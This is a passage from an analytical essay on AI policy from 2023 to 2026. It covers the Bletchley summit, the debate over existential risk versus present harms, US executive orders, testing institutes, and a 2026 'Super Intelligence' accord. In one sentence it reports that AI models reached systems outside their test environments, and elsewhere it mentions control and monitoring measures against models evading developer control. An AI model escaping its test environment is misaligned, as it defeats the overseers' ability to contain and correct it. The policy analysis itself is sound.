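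According to the chair's summary, several participants at the summit thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, with "gates" for it to pass before release, or that officials might test models early in training. These ideas went well beyond the white paper, but the summary does not name the people who suggested them, who may have been academics or campaigners rather than ministers. The participants left the ideas for later summits.

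### Harris and the meaning of "existential"

On the opening day of Sunak's summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity" and called these threats profound "without question". She acknowledged existential risk more clearly than Sunak did, but both her examples were of misuse, and she did not mention losing control of AI.

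She then applied the word "existential" to harms that were already happening. If an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. By her definition, AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

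Harris also announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models. It would sit inside the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023). The two governments were building similar institutions but disagreed about their purpose. Harris was more willing than Sunak to regulate. She called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step, warned that some firms put profit before safety when government oversight is weak, and asked Congress to legislate.

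Her speech borrowed the vocabulary of existential risk to lend weight to other causes, which could be a sign of how respectable the idea had become. But if "existential" also covers a canceled health plan, a politician can promise to fight existential threats without doing anything about human extinction. Participants at the summit also disagreed about which risks should come first, though the chair recorded a view that work on one kind did not exclude work on the other.

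### Did existential risk distract from present harms?

Critics of the new agenda had been making a sharper version of Harris's point for months. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment, encourages countries to race and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also thought it let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October that putting hypothetical harms first diverts money and legislators' attention. Experts made similar complaints in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* after Sunak's Royal Society speech.

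The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that *Nature* had ignored a basic rule of risk management. The rule, which gives Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) its title, is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100.

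For a threat to the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the calculation is

(100,000 × 365) ÷ 3 ≈ 12 million flights per accident,

which Price rounds to a risk of 1 in 10 million. Someone who wants to set existential risk aside should therefore be confident that the probability is lower than that. In a well-known survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction was 5%, or 500,000 times as high.

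Price answers the objection that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe. The probabilities claimed for AI, he says, are far from tiny and come from leading AI scientists. They are still guesses, but a critic would have to believe that the researchers were wrong by an enormous factor. The argument works against the view that existential risk deserves no attention. It works much less well against Buolamwini, who objected to what that attention displaces. Price replies that governments should handle both kinds of risk together, which is sensible but doesn't show that they did.

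Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 members of the public, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks. The existential stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones.

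One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. A more serious limitation is that the study measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, whereas Buolamwini was concerned with budgets and legislatures.

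The evidence on governments and funders is less systematic. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into its premises and found most of them poorly supported. They point out that Biden's executive order dealt at length with bias, fraud and jobs, that Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organizations working on present harms were still raising money. As another example, Harris announced in her speech that ten foundations had committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, but the facts they cite are easy to check.

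Interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT, so spending on present harms could have grown and still have been smaller than it would otherwise have been. Search traffic data cannot rule that out. Bletchley is the critics' best example, because three of the four roundtables on risk covered frontier dangers and only one covered AI's effects on society. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally focuses on global problems, much as climate summits focus on warming rather than the loss of local habitats. The £100 million that Britain put into frontier safety had been meant for promoting the technology, not for work on bias or privacy.

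## How deep did the change go, and did it last?

The senators and ministers who talked about frontier risk in 2023 were a small group, and many had heard from the same experts and executives. Local politicians' views better indicate how far the change had spread. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. The first covered 524 officials in spring 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out, and the second covered a separate sample of 504 a year later. Both groups answered the same questions. They predicted AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 on matters such as jobs, surveillance and democracy, said whether government should regulate AI, and rated policies from a list of 15.

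Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans than the earlier one, so the party mix cannot explain the rise. But Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the officials' predictions for 2025 to 2050 or in their views on any particular policy. Each official rated only five of the policies, so the survey could easily have missed small changes. On one broader question, about AI's overall effect up to 2100, however, negative views rose from 35% to 55%.

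Many Republican officials had therefore come to accept the general idea of regulating AI, apparently without becoming more supportive of any specific rule. That acceptance was also easy to express, since 57% of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. We can learn little from it about frontier risk, because none of the predictions concerned extinction or loss of human control, and none of the 15 policies was a license or a reporting duty for developers of advanced models.

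Counts of bills have the same limitation. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite, a 440% increase, which implies about 35 the year before. They enacted 14 of them, or 7%. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas passed laws on AI in law enforcement, while other states restricted automated profiling or deepfakes in political advertising, or set up groups to study AI. In Congress, the number of AI bills roughly doubled, from 88 to 181. A bill about deepfakes adds as much to these totals as a bill to license frontier models, so the totals measure attention to AI in general.

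### The retreat of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it among the orders he rescinded that day as "harmful". The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal. Few people can have voted on the issue, but the promise evidently did not hurt Trump, who won the election. The order's reporting requirement was in force for less than 15 months, which is too short to count as a lasting change.

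Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to innovation and economic opportunity. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector just as it's taking off". Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

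The statement that the two governments refused to sign was mainly about access, sustainability and labor markets, and the British government complained that it did too little about global governance and national security. The refusals therefore don't show a joint retreat from frontier risk. Vance's speech is better evidence of a retreat.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had demanded binding rules for frontier developers when Labour was in opposition but had not yet introduced a bill. He said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

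Sam Altman also changed his position. In May 2025, two years after proposing that developers should need a license, he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025) called this an about-face. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, is one of his harshest critics. Republicans as a whole, Marcus wrote, had become far more resistant to AI regulation, although local support had risen fastest in their party. He also wrote that OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act in 2023, while Altman was asking Congress for rules. If so, Altman's support for licensing was a poor guide to what the industry would accept.

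Some people in AI safety had feared a reversal. In 2023, one of them warned colleagues on an online forum that the year's alarm might look silly by 2028 if no catastrophe had occurred, and that politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade when the danger became real. Others replied that AI would keep improving too visibly for anyone to dismiss the warnings as a false alarm. The reversal came sooner than the forum writer expected, and for a different reason. Vance and Altman objected that regulation would hurt the United States, without needing to argue that the 2023 predictions had failed.

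### What survived

Trump's revocation left the American testing institute in place, and its work grew. The institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what a model can do.

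NIST says the new agreements "build on previously announced partnerships". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies those partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made when Joe Biden was president. CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

Both institutes outlasted the governments that created them. A Republican president kept the American one, and Labour kept the British one after defeating the Conservatives in July 2024. The institutes therefore pass the test of persistence, but they were also the measures that burdened the companies least. The new American agreements, for example, support "voluntary product improvements".

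Governments kept holding AI summits, in Seoul in 2024 and New Delhi in February 2026, and another is planned for Geneva in 2027. The scientific review they backed at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

One idea from Biden's order also survived in state law. In September 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the order, and counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. A binding duty based on frontier risk had therefore become acceptable, at least in one Democratic state.

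### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration began to change course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the administration's next moves to this announcement. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, an idea that pollsters had asked Americans about in early 2023. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected, and the administration did not pursue the idea.

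The White House planned to sign a milder order on 21 May, but Trump postponed it, reportedly because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead (Fortune, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the draft had asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, and the signed order reduced this to up to 30 days.

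The text of the new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, differs from Biden's on almost every point:

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Initially, those above a published threshold of training computation | Those above a threshold on a classified test of cyber abilities |
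| **Dangers that define them** | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| **Role of developers** | Compulsory reports on training plans, security and safety tests | Voluntary access to the model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners |
| **Agency in charge** | Commerce Department | National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count |
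| **License to release a model** | None | None, with a clause stating that the section does not authorize one |
| **Other subjects** | Civil rights, workers, consumers, privacy, immigration | Defense of government networks and infrastructure, prosecution of AI-aided hackers |

The 2026 order is weaker in that a company can decline to take part. But when a company does take part, officials can examine the model itself instead of reading reports about it. This may change little in practice, since most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to CSIS.

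More importantly, the subject has narrowed. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning systems with human values, to AI security, which includes protection from cyberattacks. The June 2026 order does not mention loss of control.

The same analysis briefly mentions that the administration had taken a far more forceful step, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Neither order provides for this. It suggests that the government was prepared to go further than the voluntary framework indicates once it judged a particular model dangerous.

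### The Accord and the call for a ban

Loss of control returned to presidential policy in September, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

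1. internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any hacking its developers did not intend;
2. an internal team to check that this monitoring works;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board to oversee all of this.

Biden's White House had turned some of its voluntary commitments of 2023 into a legal duty within four months. The Accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but Trump showed little interest in that. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". Vance held to his position from Paris and, according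 to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they must announce by the end of December how they will put the controls in place. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline and still release a model before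 anyone outside had assessed its controls.

In Britain, meanwhile, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much more drastic policy. His bill, introduced on 8 September, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

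In May 2023, American senators dismissed even a six-month pause. By September 2026, former British ministers could publicly call for a permanent ban alongside their political opponents. This is a better example of an Overton shift than anything said at Bletchley, but it is still limited. The signatories make up only about 5% of the two houses of Parliament, backbench bills of this kind rarely become law, and opposing a technology that nobody sells yet is easier than restricting one that voters use every day.

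### Why did Washington return to the subject?

One explanation is that the events of 2023 widened the Overton window and built institutions that officials relied on in 2026. The main evidence is CAISI. When Mythos appeared, the US government already had a testing body, agreements with developers and experience evaluating unreleased models. CSIS judges that the June order largely extends this practice to more federal agencies, and the Congressional Research Service finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. CAISI had already done evaluations before the June order, which Arnold & Porter overlook when they write that the order puts the government into the development process "for the first time".

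However, officials gave little credit to 2023. NIST came closest when it referred to previous partnerships, but it did not mention Biden or Bletchley. The June order mentions the previous administration only to condemn its "bureaucratic constraints". This proves little, since Trump's officials had obvious political reasons not to praise Biden's work. Their choice of agency is better evidence. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observes that the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models the framework covers, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST would have been the natural choice if the administration had simply been building on the work of 2023.

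Alternatively, new capabilities and security incidents may have moved the window again. The timing supports this. The administration spent 15 months moving away from regulation, but its officials were discussing licenses within weeks of the Mythos announcement. So does the content of the new policies. The June order deals with the cyber abilities that Anthropic had just announced and leaves out biological weapons, which had been a main concern in 2023. The Accord's language about unintended hacking followed disclosures of such hacking.

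The new capabilities and incidents better explain why and when the administration acted. The institutions left over from 2023 help explain what it did, because voluntary testing was already running and companies had accepted it.

It is harder to show that 2023 made federal officials more willing to restrict AI companies. In May 2023, senators from both parties openly favored licensing frontier models. Three years later, with far more capable systems in use, a senior White House official raised the idea, but the president signed an order stating that it did not authorize licensing. CSIS attributes the White House's caution partly to the influence of technology executives, and reports that Americans overwhelmingly want the federal government to regulate AI even if that slows innovation. If voters hold that view firmly, the Overton window may be wider than federal policy suggests.
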